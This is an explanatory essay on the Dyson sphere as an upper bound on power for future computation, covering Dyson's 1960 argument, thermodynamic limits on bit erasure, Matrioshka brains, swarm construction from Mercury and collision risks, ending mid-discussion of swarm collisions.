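# The Dyson sphere as an upper bound on energy for future computation

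## What Dyson proposed and where the energy figure comes from

A Dyson sphere is a hypothetical collection of artificial material around a star that captures a large share of the star's light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 as something astronomers might look for around other stars. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts of light. Writers on the long-term future and on artificial intelligence have since treated that figure as a ceiling on the power a civilisation in one planetary system could use for computing.

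### Power, luminosity and waste heat

Power is the rate at which energy flows, and one watt is one joule per second. A star's luminosity is the total power it radiates in all directions. Astronomers calculate the Sun's luminosity by measuring how much power sunlight delivers per square metre at a known distance, then multiplying by the area of a sphere with that radius. At the Earth's average distance from the Sun, which is one astronomical unit (au) or about 1.496 × 10^11 metres, satellites record about 1,361 watts on each square metre that faces the Sun. A sphere of that radius has an area of 4π × (1.496 × 10^11)^2, or 2.81 × 10^23 square metres, so the Sun's luminosity is about 3.83 × 10^26 watts. That is about 20 trillion times humanity's total energy supply, which is roughly 19 terawatts (1.9 × 10^13 watts) according to Ventura (2026), in *The Kardashev Scale Doesn’t Describe Aliens.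 It Describes Us*.

A structure that captures this light must also release the energy. A motor or a processor turns the energy into motion or electrical signals for a while, and friction and resistance then turn these into heat. If a structure with the mass of Jupiter and the heat capacity of rock absorbed all sunlight and released nothing, it would warm by about 17 °C a day. But a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so the structure would warm only until it radiated as much energy as it absorbed. Storage can delay the release, and a transmitter could send some of the energy away as a beam. Even so, a civilisation that runs on a steady supply of starlight eventually gives off as much power as it takes in, nearly all of it as waste heat.

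Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,800 kelvins (K, degrees above absolute zero), but a structure at a few hundred kelvins radiates that energy back out as infrared, at wavelengths too long for the eye to see. In a 1998 Web of Stories interview, *Detecting aliens through artificial sources of infra-red*, Dyson used the Earth as an example. He said an infrared telescope pointed down at night would show the flares of oil fields first, and then the big cities.

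### The argument of 1960

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison urged astronomers to listen for radio messages from other civilisations, a method that works only if somebody is transmitting. Dyson's *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, a one-page report in the journal *Science*, described a way to find civilisations that did not want to be found or had never thought of sending a message.

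Dyson observed that industry develops very fast compared with the life of a star, so any civilisation that astronomers detected would probably be millions of years old. He took it as a working hypothesis that its population would have expanded until it was limited by its supplies of matter and energy. He estimated those limits using our own solar system as a model. Humanity's energy supply in 1960 was, on a generous estimate, 10^20 ergs per second, or 10^13 watts (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule). The Sun's output was 4 × 10^33 ergs per second, or 4 × 10^26 watts. For building material he looked to Jupiter, which has a mass of 2 × 10^30 grams.

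Dyson expected readers to object to calling a planet and a star "accessible", so he first calculated how long growth would take to reach that scale. At 1 percent a year, an economy grows by a factor of 10^12 in about 2,780 years, which he rounded to 3,000. Growing from 10^13 watts to the full output of the Sun requires a factor of 4 × 10^13, which takes about 3,150 years at the same rate. The rate is an assumption, but the conclusion is not very sensitive to it. At 2 percent, the same growth takes about 1,600 years, and either period is very short compared with the billions of years that a star like the Sun shines.

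Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would require about 10^44 ergs. The Sun emits 4 × 10^33 ergs per second, so this is 2.5 × 10^10 seconds of sunlight, or 800 years. The estimate is reasonable, because a uniform ball with Jupiter's mass and radius needs about 2 × 10^43 ergs to overcome its own gravity, which leaves a factor of five for moving the pieces and for losses. The builders would have the Sun's whole output only once they had finished, so the 800 years is not an estimate of construction time.

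The sum about thickness is worth doing in full. Dyson imagined Jupiter's mass spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun:

- The radius is 2 au, or 3 × 10^13 centimetres.
- The area is 4π × (3 × 10^13)^2, or about 1.1 × 10^28 square centimetres.
- Dividing 2 × 10^30 grams by that area gives about 180 grams per square centimetre, which Dyson rounded to 200.

At the density of water, this would form a layer a little under 2 metres thick, and a somewhat lighter material would give the paper's figure of "2 to 3 meters". Dyson thought this was enough for a comfortable habitat and all the machinery needed to exploit the sunlight.

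Dyson found it remarkable that these magnitudes fitted together, and he concluded that within a few thousand years of beginning industrial development, a species should be found living in an artificial biosphere around its star. His arithmetic makes a case only that the matter, energy and time would suffice. The conclusion that a species would actually build such a biosphere depends on his premise of relentless growth, for which he gave little argument beyond the phrase "Malthusian pressures".

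The sphere's distance from the Sun determines its temperature. At 2 au each square metre receives 340 watts, and a surface that radiates all of this outwards settles at about 278 K, or 5 °C, inside the range of 200 to 300 K that Dyson gave. Such a surface glows most strongly near a wavelength of 10 microns, and the Earth's atmosphere happens to be transparent between 8 and 12 microns. The whole proposal depended on this, because it meant that astronomers could start searching with existing ground-based telescopes. Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere* moves the shell in to the Earth's orbit, where the same calculation gives about 120 °C, too hot for anyone to live on it. The total power would be the same at either distance, but the smaller sphere would be hotter because it absorbs the same light over less area.

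Dyson wrote, "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system," only that it may have happened in others. He recommended an infrared search of the whole sky if possible, and otherwise of the areas around visible stars, especially those known to have an invisible companion.

### Shell, swarm and sphere

The paper describes "a spherical shell revolving around the sun", and many readers took this literally. According to Robert Bradbury's mailing-list post *HISTORY: Dyson Shells* (1999), *Science News* was calling it a ball within weeks, and physicists then wrote to *Science* to object that such a ball could not exist or could not be stable. Dyson replied the same year that a solid shell or ring would be "mechanically impossible" and that he had in mind a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits around the star" (quoted in the astronomer Jason Wright's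 2020 review, *Dyson Spheres*). Dyson added that the swarm would give off infrared however it was built, and that finding such a glow would not by itself prove that aliens existed.

In Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, also from 1998, Dyson blamed the confusion on his phrase "artificial biosphere". He said he had meant an inhabited region of any shape, and that science fiction writers had turned it into a rigid globe. Bradbury at first defended him, pointing out that the paper never uses the noun "sphere", but by 2001, in *Re: Dyson shell redux*, he had come to think the paper rather poorly written. His later judgement seems fairer, because a shell with a stated thickness and a habitable interior is not an obvious way to describe a cloud of satellites.

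The term "Dyson sphere" has never had a fully settled meaning. Wright applies it to any collection of artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, whatever its geometry, which is close to the most useful convention. Under this usage, a Dyson shell is the solid version, and a Dyson swarm consists of many separate objects on their own orbits. The distinction matters a great deal to an engineer but doesn't affect the energy figure, which is a property of the star.

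Dyson discussed the engineering in a longer 1966 essay for a volume in honour of the physicist Hans Bethe. His rule was to ask only what the laws of physics permit. By that standard, as Wright summarises it, nothing prevents the construction of light, rigid structures up to a million kilometres across, less than a hundredth of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Taking a planet apart is also possible. Dyson's method was to use the planet as the rotor of an enormous electric motor and spin it faster until material flew off at the equator. "I wasn't advocating that," he told Web of Stories; for his purpose, it was enough that aliens might have done it.

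Dyson always said that the idea was not his own. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) describes stars surrounded by "a gauze of light traps" that collect their energy for intelligent use, and Dyson told the journal Glass Bead that if the object had to carry anyone's name, it should be Stapledon's. In a 2008 interview with *Slate*, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he called the whole thing "a little joke". He was probably not entirely joking, since six years after his original proposal he worked out how to dismantle a planet, but the energy figure does not depend on how serious he was.

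### From habitat to power plant for computers

In 1960, Dyson was interested in energy as a way to support a population. The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, writing in 1964, wanted to know how powerful a radio transmitter another civilisation might have, so he classified civilisations by the power available to them. According to Ventura's account of the original figures, Type I had about 4 terawatts, near the human level at the time, Type II had the luminosity of a star like the Sun, and Type III had that of about 100 billion such stars. Kardashev also projected growth of 1 percent a year into the future and calculated that humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years. His result does not independently confirm Dyson's estimate, because both men assumed nearly the same growth rate and used the Sun's output. According to Wright, Kardashev's paper is also apparently the first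 to use the term "Dyson sphere".

"Type II" can mean different amounts of power, depending on which version of the scale a writer uses. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed a decimal scale on which Type 1.0 is 10^16 watts and each further whole number is 10^10 times more. Type 2.0 is then 10^26 watts, about a quarter of the Sun's output, and the Sun's full output is roughly Type 2.06.

Transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology, brought computers into the discussion on their mailing lists in the 1990s. One of their favourite ideas was the "Jupiter brain", a computer the size of a planet. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *Re: Meme trace*, traced it to Keith Henson's scheme for converting the mass of Jupiter into hardware that would run copies of himself. In July of that year Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, declared the design obsolete.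 He argued that an object as small as Jupiter could not take in a star's full output without melting, and that a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant through its interior.

Bradbury proposed spreading the computer around the star in nested layers and called it a "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian dolls. The innermost layer runs hot on direct starlight, and each layer further out runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. He thought that a single layer might use about 30 percent of the star's power and a nested set 80 to 90 percent, though the extra layers might not yield more computation. He said the whole structure would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of the human population. He did not derive these numbers in the post.

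A month later Bradbury explained why he had dropped the inhabitants. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis had claimed in 1985 that separate structures in space would intercept only 1 percent of a star's light. Bradbury could not tell where the number came from, but suspected that it assumed structures massive enough to hold people down by gravity. He suggested that one could either engineer humans who did not need gravity or "do away with the humans entirely" and fill the orbits with computers, which need far less mass. On this view Dyson's habitable shell, 2 to 3 metres thick, has no purpose, and the Sun's output is the only one of his original quantities that still matters as a limit.

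Sandberg, who later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, treated the subject more systematically in *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999). According to the abstract, which the economist Robin Hanson (1999) circulated in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*, the paper reviews the physical limits on density, speed, size, energy dissipation and communication. Vice reports that Sandberg thought it fairly likely that Dyson spheres would power star-sized computers. But one of the machines he worked out in detail, a planet-sized computer named Zeus, ran on fusion reactors instead of starlight.

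### The ceiling

Zeus shows why the limit needs careful wording. A civilisation that runs only on the light of one star, collected as the star emits it, cannot sustain a power consumption above the star's luminosity, which is 3.8 × 10^26 watts for the Sun. A civilisation that fused hydrogen from a star or a giant planet in its own reactors, or that reached a second star, would be drawing on another source, so this limit would not apply. A civilisation could also exceed the limit temporarily by using stored energy.

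The figure also assumes that the Sun's output stays at its present level. A sphere would send some light and heat back onto the star, and Wright describes the effect on the star's structure and luminosity as still unexplored. For a partial swarm, the upper bound is proportional to the light it intercepts. A swarm that catches a tenth of the sunlight has 3.8 × 10^25 watts available, before losses in converting light to electricity.

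## How to turn a star's power into a rate of computation

Dividing the limit on power by the energy each operation needs gives a limit on the rate of computation. That energy depends mostly on the hardware, but physics sets a minimum, which is lower for a computer that releases its heat at a lower temperature. The fullest calculation for a Dyson sphere, in Wright's *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), combines the amount of light the sphere catches, the temperature of its radiator, the share of that light's energy that can do work, and the energy needed to erase a bit.

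### From starlight to erased bits

The optical depth of a swarm, τ, is the total area of its objects divided by the area of the sphere they orbit on, 4πR². At τ = 1 the objects have enough area to catch all the star's light, but on random orbits they shade one another. The share they catch is 1 − e^(−τ), which is about 10 percent at τ = 0.1, 63 percent at τ = 1 and 95 percent at τ = 3. A complete shell catches all the light, so it is the simplest case to use in the rest of the calculation.

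Each square metre of the shell at temperature T emits σT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8 W m⁻² K⁻⁴. A shell of radius R that absorbs the star's full luminosity L and radiates all of it outwards therefore satisfies L = 4πR²σT⁴, which gives 394 K at 1 au from the Sun. At the same distance, a thin panel that radiates from both faces reaches 331 K, and a small ball that radiates from its whole surface reaches 278 K. Published temperatures for 1 au can differ this much because they assume different shapes and radiating surfaces.

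The radiator must also shed the energy used for computing, since that energy ends up as heat. If the sphere instead sent its useful energy away as a radio beam, the radiator could be much cooler, and Wright gives a temperature of 160 K at 1 au for this case.

Only part of the light can do work, because sunlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder, which the sphere must expel along with some of the energy. The largest share that can do work is the Carnot efficiency, 1 − T/T*, where T* is the star's surface temperature. With T* = 5,772 K and T = 394 K, it is 93 percent. This limit is hard to approach, partly because a surface that absorbs starlight also radiates back towards the star. As a proof of principle, Wright avoids this problem with optical circulators, which send incoming and outgoing light along different paths. A more conventional heat engine running at maximum power would reach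 1 − √(T/T*), or 74 percent, which lowers the final answer by only about a fifth.

The last quantity is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing a bit sets it to 0, whether it was 0 or 1 before. This lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. At temperature T, the heat released is therefore at least kT ln 2, which is 3.8 × 10^−21 joules at 394 K. Ordinary logic routinely loses information. For example, an AND gate has two inputs and one output, and an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs.

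Dividing 93 percent of the Sun's output by kT ln 2 gives 9.5 × 10^46 erasures per second. Wright's 2020 review used this method and rounded the answer to 10^47. His 2023 paper corrects the formula by adding a factor of 4/3:

r = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*)

### Where the 4/3 comes from

The correction comes from counting entropy instead of energy. Thermal radiation at temperature T carries σT⁴ of energy and (4/3)σT³ of entropy from each square metre every second, so each joule carries 4/(3T) of entropy. This is more than the 1/T that a joule of heat carries between two solid objects, because light exerts pressure.

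A complete sphere takes in entropy at a rate of 4L/(3T*) and releases it at a rate of 4L/(3T). In an ideal machine, computation creates all of the difference. Each erasure creates k ln 2, so the number of erasures per second is

r = (4L / 3k ln 2) × (1/T − 1/T*),

which is the same formula with the terms rearranged.

The result seems to allow erasures at three quarters of the Landauer limit. Wright explains that the limit strictly applies to a small amount of heat released at one temperature. In an imagined radiator warming up from cold, the first heat leaves at a lower temperature and carries more entropy per joule, and adding up all the heat gives the factor of 4/3. This gain would be hard to use in an actual machine, because a processor that passes its heat to a radiator at temperature T must still release the full kT ln 2 per erasure. The extra entropy appears only when the radiator emits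 into empty space. The factor therefore belongs in an upper bound, but an estimate for a particular machine should probably leave it out. Garrett (2026) leaves it out in *Slysh haloes* and calls the result conservative.

### What the Sun could run

For the Sun, the corrected formula gives 1.3 × 10^47 bit erasures per second at 1 au. A shell with its radiator at 12 K would allow 4.4 × 10^48 per second, but its radius would be about 1,080 au. Light from other stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang keep any passive radiator in this part of the galaxy above roughly 4 K, and Wright's 2020 review puts the maximum rate near that temperature at about 10^49 erasures per second.

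Bradbury's estimate for a Matrioshka brain was much lower, at 10^42 operations per second, or about 2.6 × 10^15 operations per joule of sunlight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used it in arguments about the long-term future. Bradbury had in mind the mechanical nanocomputers that the engineer Eric Drexler designed on paper in *Nanosystems* (1992), which would compute by sliding molecular rods. Drexler calculated that they would perform about 10^16 instructions per joule, and multiplying that by a round 10^26 watts gives 10^42 per second. The estimate is therefore a forecast for one kind of hardware, and better hardware would not violate the laws of physics. Bradbury described his paper on Matrioshka brains as "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation.

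Existing hardware would do far less with the same power. At 10^12 operations per joule, an assumed round figure for a 2026 AI chip, the Sun could power about 4 × 10^38 operations per second. In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) found that a star could support 9 × 10^18 times the computing power of the Sunway TaihuLight, then the fastest supercomputer, or about 10^36 operations per second.

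| Computer using the Sun's whole output | Unit | Per joule of sunlight | Per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, radiator at 12 K | bit erasures | 1.2 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^48 |
| Ideal, shell at 1 au (394 K) | bit erasures | 3.3 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^47 |
| Bradbury's Matrioshka brain | instructions | 2.6 × 10^15 | 10^42 |
| AI chips, assumed efficiency | floating-point operations | 10^12 | 4 × 10^38 |
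| 2017 supercomputer, from Eddison and colleagues | floating-point operations | 3 × 10^9 | 10^36 |

The rows use different units, so the ratio between two rows does not measure the room for improvement. A floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, takes many logic gates and could erase hundreds or thousands of bits. These operations also differ in size, since AI chips usually work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer and supercomputer rankings use 64. Each of Bradbury's operations uses enough energy for about 100,000 bit erasures at 394 K, and each operation on the AI chip uses enough for about 270 million. The energy beyond a single erasure is partly waste and partly needed for the work that one operation involves.

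"Brain operations" are harder still to convert, because nobody knows how many computer operations would reproduce what a brain does. Bradbury's claim that a Matrioshka brain would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of humanity, combined with his figure of 10^42 operations per second, implies 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second for each person. A different estimate for the brain could give a very different number of minds for the same star.

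### Hot and small, or cold and large

A larger sphere is colder and computes faster, since r rises as T falls, but material is limited and the returns diminish quickly. Far from the star, the rate of computation grows as the square root of the radius, and so as the fourth root of the area. If the thickness stays the same, mass grows in proportion to area, so doubling the computation takes 16 times the mass. A shell at 12 K needs more than a million times the area of one at 1 au, but computes only about 35 times as fast.

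Wright concludes that small, hot spheres make the best use of mass. The formula's best position for a single satellite is less than two stellar radii from the star's centre. Real materials would melt there, so in practice the satellite should orbit as close as it can survive. As builders add more satellites, the satellites start to shade one another, and moving them outwards becomes worthwhile. For computing, the best distance for a large swarm is about 70 percent of the radius of a shell with the same total area, which corresponds to an optical depth of about 2.

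Garrett, an astronomer at Jodrell Bank in England, accepts these scalings but disputes that mass would be the main constraint. He argues that a long-lived civilisation would run short of energy first, and so would want the most computation per joule. He expects it to compute at 5 to 28 K, which for the Sun means a distance of roughly 100 to 3,000 au. He calls such a swarm a "Slysh halo", after V. I. Slysh, who proposed searching for cold Dyson spheres in 1985.

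Refrigerating a computer close to the star would cancel the saving from running it cold, because moving one joule of heat from a processor at 12 K to a radiator at 394 K takes at least 32 joules of work. Far from the star, a computer can stay cold without refrigeration, and some materials become superconducting. Sunlight is very weak there, but a panel large enough to power the computer is also large enough to radiate its heat at the local temperature, so one sheet can do both.

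Garrett estimates the mass of these sheets with the formula

M = Pμ / [2εσ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)],

where P is the power, μ is the mass per square metre, ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, and T₀ is the 2.7 K of the cosmic background. The 2 is there because a sheet radiates from both faces. A closed shell radiates only outwards and needs twice the mass. For a perfect emitter at 12 K and 5 grams per square metre, within the range of present solar sails, he obtains the following:

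| Power | Mass of sheet | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^13 W (humanity today) | 4 × 10^13 kg | a fifth of Halley's Comet |
| 3.8 × 10^22 W (a ten-thousandth of sunlight) | 8 × 10^22 kg | 1.3 times the present Kuiper belt |
| 5.7 × 10^23 W (all the light of a small red dwarf) | 1.2 × 10^24 kg | a fifth of the Earth |
| 3.8 × 10^26 W (all the light of the Sun) | 8 × 10^26 kg | 0.4 of Jupiter |

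There is a good case for modest cold swarms, which could use comets and other small bodies already far from the star. The case is weaker for capturing the Sun's full output, because the thin film alone would take 0.4 Jupiter masses, with no allowance for supports, and the builders would have to take apart a giant planet to get it. Communication within a cold computer would also be slow. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross a shell at 1 au and 12 days to cross one large enough to run at 12 K.

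Garrett says that nobody can settle in advance which constraint would be the limiting one. An upper bound should still use the cold figure, because a limit on what is possible should not depend on what the builders find economical. A forecast of what they would build should probably use a much warmer sphere. In both cases, only computers near the Landauer limit benefit from the cold. A chip that uses 10^−12 joules per operation at any temperature would gain almost nothing from moving out to 1,000 au.

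### Do nested shells help?

The entropy calculation also shows that the inner shells of a Matrioshka brain add no computation if the computers are ideal. Suppose an inner shell radiates at T₁ and an outer shell runs on its waste heat and radiates at T₂. The inner shell's rate is proportional to 1/T₁ − 1/T*, and the outer shell's to 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel in the sum, so the total is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which the outer shell could have achieved alone. With less efficient engines, adding the inner shell lowers the total.

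Wright allows an exception for computers that use far more energy than the Landauer limit, if the energy per operation doesn't depend on temperature. Such computers can use the same energy again at each layer. A processor turns electricity into heat, and the next shell can turn most of that heat back into work if its own radiator is much colder. With five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K, Wright calculates that the total work done inside the structure would be 3.56 times the star's output. The total counts the same energy each time a shell uses it, so no energy is created.

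The exception is broad and includes today's chips, if they could work at those temperatures, and quite possibly the nanocomputers behind Bradbury's figure of 10^42. Nesting could therefore bring a severalfold gain for an imperfect computer, although it would not help a perfect one.

Bradbury also had reasons for nesting that the entropy calculation leaves out. In a mailing-list reply, *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), he explained that computers made of different materials tolerate different temperatures. Each would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, which would keep communication delays short and use more of the solar system's elements. The cryptographer Wei Dai had objected that the parts of a Matrioshka brain would heat one another. Bradbury replied that every layer radiates only outwards, which answers the objection for a single star, but he conceded that neighbouring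 Matrioshka brains would heat each other.

### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies to erasing information, but a computer can compute without erasing any. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It can work out an answer, copy the answer to blank memory, and then undo the calculation to clear its workspace without erasing anything. Bradbury noted that this requires extra time to undo the calculation, extra circuitry, or both.

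Dai suggested that the core of a stellar computer should send all the bits it needs to erase to sites at the edge of the civilisation or around black holes. The core could then stay compact while the erasures took place somewhere cold. Bradbury liked the idea of using black holes but thought a single dense core would be as hard to cool as a Jupiter brain.

Engineers have started to build reversible hardware, including Ice River, a chip that the British startup Vaire tested in 2025. Its logic can run backwards and its voltages change gradually, whereas an ordinary chip switches them abruptly and loses energy as heat (Science News, *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*). In August it used around 30 percent less energy than a conventional chip on the same computations, according to Science News' *Low power, high tech*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible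 Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors. If the factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, 1.41 is a saving of 29 percent, which agrees with the August result. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Vaire thought it could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

The test chip's logic consisted of simple circuits (shift registers and adders). Vaire's Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that a second chip would focus on logic and competitive performance. Ice River shows that a working circuit can recover some of its energy, but the chip operates many orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit, so nearly all of its saving must come from gentler switching rather than from avoiding erasures.

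Gentler switching takes longer. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter, so two slow chips can match one fast chip on half the power. If this relation held over a wide range of speeds, a civilisation with a fixed supply of sunlight could do ten times as much computing by running 100 times as many chips at a tenth of the speed. Computation would then grow as the square root of the amount of hardware, faster than the fourth-root growth from building a larger, colder sphere.

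Physics also limits speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem says that a system with average energy E can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant, and the system need not use that energy up. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd (1999) applied the limit to the total energy of one kilogram of matter, including its mass-energy, and got 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. This is over 100 times the rate of bit erasure that the Sun's entire output could power at 12 K, so the speed limit is not a useful ceiling for a structure with the mass of a planet.

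Errors are a more serious constraint. Heat, radiation and faulty parts will sometimes flip a bit, and a computer that corrects the mistake must store information about what went wrong. Eventually its memory fills and it must erase some of it, which releases at least k ln 2 of entropy per bit. Wright argues that his formula still limits how fast a reversible computer can clear its memory, even though it no longer limits the number of logical operations. If error correction needed one erasure for every million operations, a shell at 1 au could in principle perform 1.3 × 10^53 operations per second, and a machine with fewer errors could perform more.

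## How to judge whether a swarm could be built and kept working

All of these rates assume that a structure around the Sun exists and keeps working. Anyone who claims this is feasible needs to show that the structure would hold together, that the solar system has enough material, that builders could turn the material into collectors in a reasonable time, and that the collectors would not destroy one another.

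### Why a solid shell fails

A star exerts no net pull on a uniform spherical shell around it. If the shell shifts to one side, the star pulls harder on each square metre of the near side, but more of the shell lies on the far side. Because gravity falls with the square of distance, the two effects cancel exactly. Wright shows in his 2020 review that light pressure also cancels, provided the shell lets no light out. So nothing brings a displaced shell back to the centre, and a small tug from a planet could set it drifting until it hit the star.

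Thrusters could hold the shell in place, but they need propellant. Wright considers a shell with Jupiter's mass and a planet of the same mass 1 au away. Even if the Sun's whole output powered the thrusters, they would use up the shell's entire mass as propellant in roughly 200 years. This time grows as the fourth power of the planet's distance, so with the planet 10 au away, the shell would last about 2 million years.

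Buckling is a worse problem. The star's gravity presses each square metre of the shell inwards with a pressure of GMρd/R², where G is the gravitational constant, M is the star's mass, ρ is the shell's density, d is its thickness and R is its radius. A thin sphere buckles when the pressure exceeds roughly E(d/R)², where E is the stiffness of the material. The shell therefore needs a stiffness of at least

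E ≈ GMρ/d.

The radius cancels out, so moving the shell further out does not help. A shell 10 metres thick with the density of water would need a stiffness of about 10^13 gigapascals, roughly a billion times that of carbyne, a form of carbon that Wright gives as the strongest known material. A shell 100 km thick with a tenth of that density would still be too weak by a factor of 10,000. At 1 au, it would also weigh 1.4 times as much as the Sun and would buckle under its own gravity.

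A shell as thin as the finest gold leaf would not buckle, because the pressure of sunlight would hold it up. But it would still drift and could carry almost nothing, so a serious proposal has to use a swarm.

### How much material a swarm needs

A swarm's mass depends on its distance from the star and on how heavy each square metre of collector has to be. The table gives the mass needed to cover the whole sphere once.

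| Material | Distance from the Sun | Mass per square metre | Total mass | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitat | 2 au | 1,800 kg | 2 × 10^27 kg | Jupiter |
| Equivalent of 1 metre of water | 1 au | 1,000 kg | 2.8 × 10^26 kg | 47 Earths |
| 1 cm of light rock | 1 au | 21 kg | 6 × 10^24 kg | the Earth |
| Collectors made from Mercury | 0.39 au | 3.9 kg | 1.7 × 10^23 kg | half of Mercury |
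| Lightest absorbing film | 1 au | 0.8 g | 2 × 10^20 kg | slightly less than the asteroid Vesta |

The balance between the outward push of sunlight and the pull of the Sun's gravity determines the film's weight. Both forces fall with the square of distance, so a black sheet lighter than 0.8 grams per square metre would blow away wherever it started. The threshold for a perfect mirror is 1.53 grams because reflected light pushes twice as hard as absorbed light, according to McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*.

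The totals differ by a factor of ten million, so the solar system has enough mass for some kind of swarm. Whether it has enough for a particular design depends on how much the equipment weighs. The film's 0.8 grams would have to include the power converters, computers and radiators as well as the collecting surface. Collectors on random orbits also shade one another, so a swarm of them needs three times the sphere's area to catch 95 percent of the light, which adds to the mass.

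### How long it would take to turn Mercury into collectors

The best-known construction plan comes from Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about sending probes to other galaxies. They calculate that launching the probes would take about six hours of the Sun's output, which they need a way to collect. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, including self-replication and intelligence, and automate any task they can perform. On those assumptions, the size of a job is no obstacle if there is enough time and energy.

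Their plan is to launch material from Mercury, make it into collectors, and use the power from those collectors to launch more material. The main assumptions are:

- The builders start with 1 square kilometre of collectors.
- A third of the sunlight that the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into mining, processing and losses.
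- Half of Mercury's mass is suitable for making collectors.
- Turning the material into working collectors takes five years.

Armstrong and Sandberg find that the job would take about three decades. A simplified calculation shows why. At Mercury's distance, each square metre of collector receives about 9,100 watts, and a thirtieth of that, about 300 watts, goes into lifting material. Over five years this adds up to 4.8 × 10^10 joules. Lifting a kilogram from Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so that energy can lift 5,300 kg of material. Half of it is usable, enough to make 680 square metres of new collectors.

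The area therefore grows about 680-fold in each five-year cycle. After 25 years, the first square kilometre has grown to 1.5 × 10^14 square kilometres, about a third of 1 percent of the full sphere. Within another 16 months, these collectors could supply the 1.8 × 10^30 joules needed to take the whole planet apart. Processing the last of the material takes five more years, for a total of about 31 years.

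The result depends most on the five-year delay. A collector gathers enough energy to lift the material for its own replacement in under three days, and the builders then wait years for the factories. Changing one assumption at a time in the same calculation gives:

| Change | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 31 years |
| Start with 1 square metre of collectors | 43 years |
| A tenth of the energy for lifting | 49 years |
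| A delay of 50 years | 250 years |
| A delay of 500 years | 2,000 years |

The delay is also hard to justify, because it has to stay at five years while the factories grow from processing a few million tonnes to half a planet. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which would have taken 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. It is therefore much safer to claim that a swarm could be finished quickly compared with the life of a star than to claim that it would take decades.

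After the writer George Dvorsky popularised the scheme in 2012, the astronomer Phil Plait told *Forbes* that dismantling Mercury would take 2 × 10^30 joules, as Vice's *Forget wimpy plans and NIMBYs* reports. The Sun emits that much energy in about an hour and a half, so a complete, perfectly efficient swarm could collect it in the same time. The widely repeated objection that this would take 174 years comes from a mistaken calculation by *Forbes*, whose figure would fit a swarm that caught only a millionth of the sunlight. World of Weird Things' *why we won’t build a dyson sphere soon* (2012) objected that the calculation also ignored the self-feeding design. IFLScience's *Humanity could make our own Dyson swarm* later repeated the 174 years as the time needed to dismantle the planet, which is a different quantity.

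Heat is a more serious difficulty. The Quantum Milkman criticises the plan in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. By a rough calculation, the launchers would use about 4 × 10^22 watts in the final stage, and mining, processing and losses would use nine times as much. If all of that turned into heat on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 17,500 K to radiate it away, three times as hot as the surface of the Sun. At 700 K, close to Mercury's present daytime maximum, the planet could shed only 10^18 watts, and the work would take around half a million years.

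The builders could avoid much of this by processing the material in space. They could also launch the rock hot. A kilogram of rock heated by 1,000 K carries away about a million joules, so launchers that wasted less than about 15 percent of their energy could send their waste heat off with the cargo. Heat rules out dismantling Mercury in decades with most of the industry on the surface, but it does not rule out dismantling the planet in other ways.

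### Collisions and guidance

The finished collectors would cross one another's paths at tens of kilometres per second. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculated what would happen if nobody steered them. In a thick swarm on random orbits, a collector has its first collision after an average time of about

t = P / (2πF),

where P is the orbital period and F is the fraction of the sphere that the swarm covers. For a full swarm at 1 au this is 0.16 years, or about two months.

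The whole swarm would be destroyed much sooner, about 2.3 days from the start. Among a billion collectors, the first collision would happen within milliseconds. At 30 km per second, it would produce fragments too small to shatter another collector but large enough to crater it. Some debris from those craters would be big enough to destroy a collector, so the damage would accelerate.

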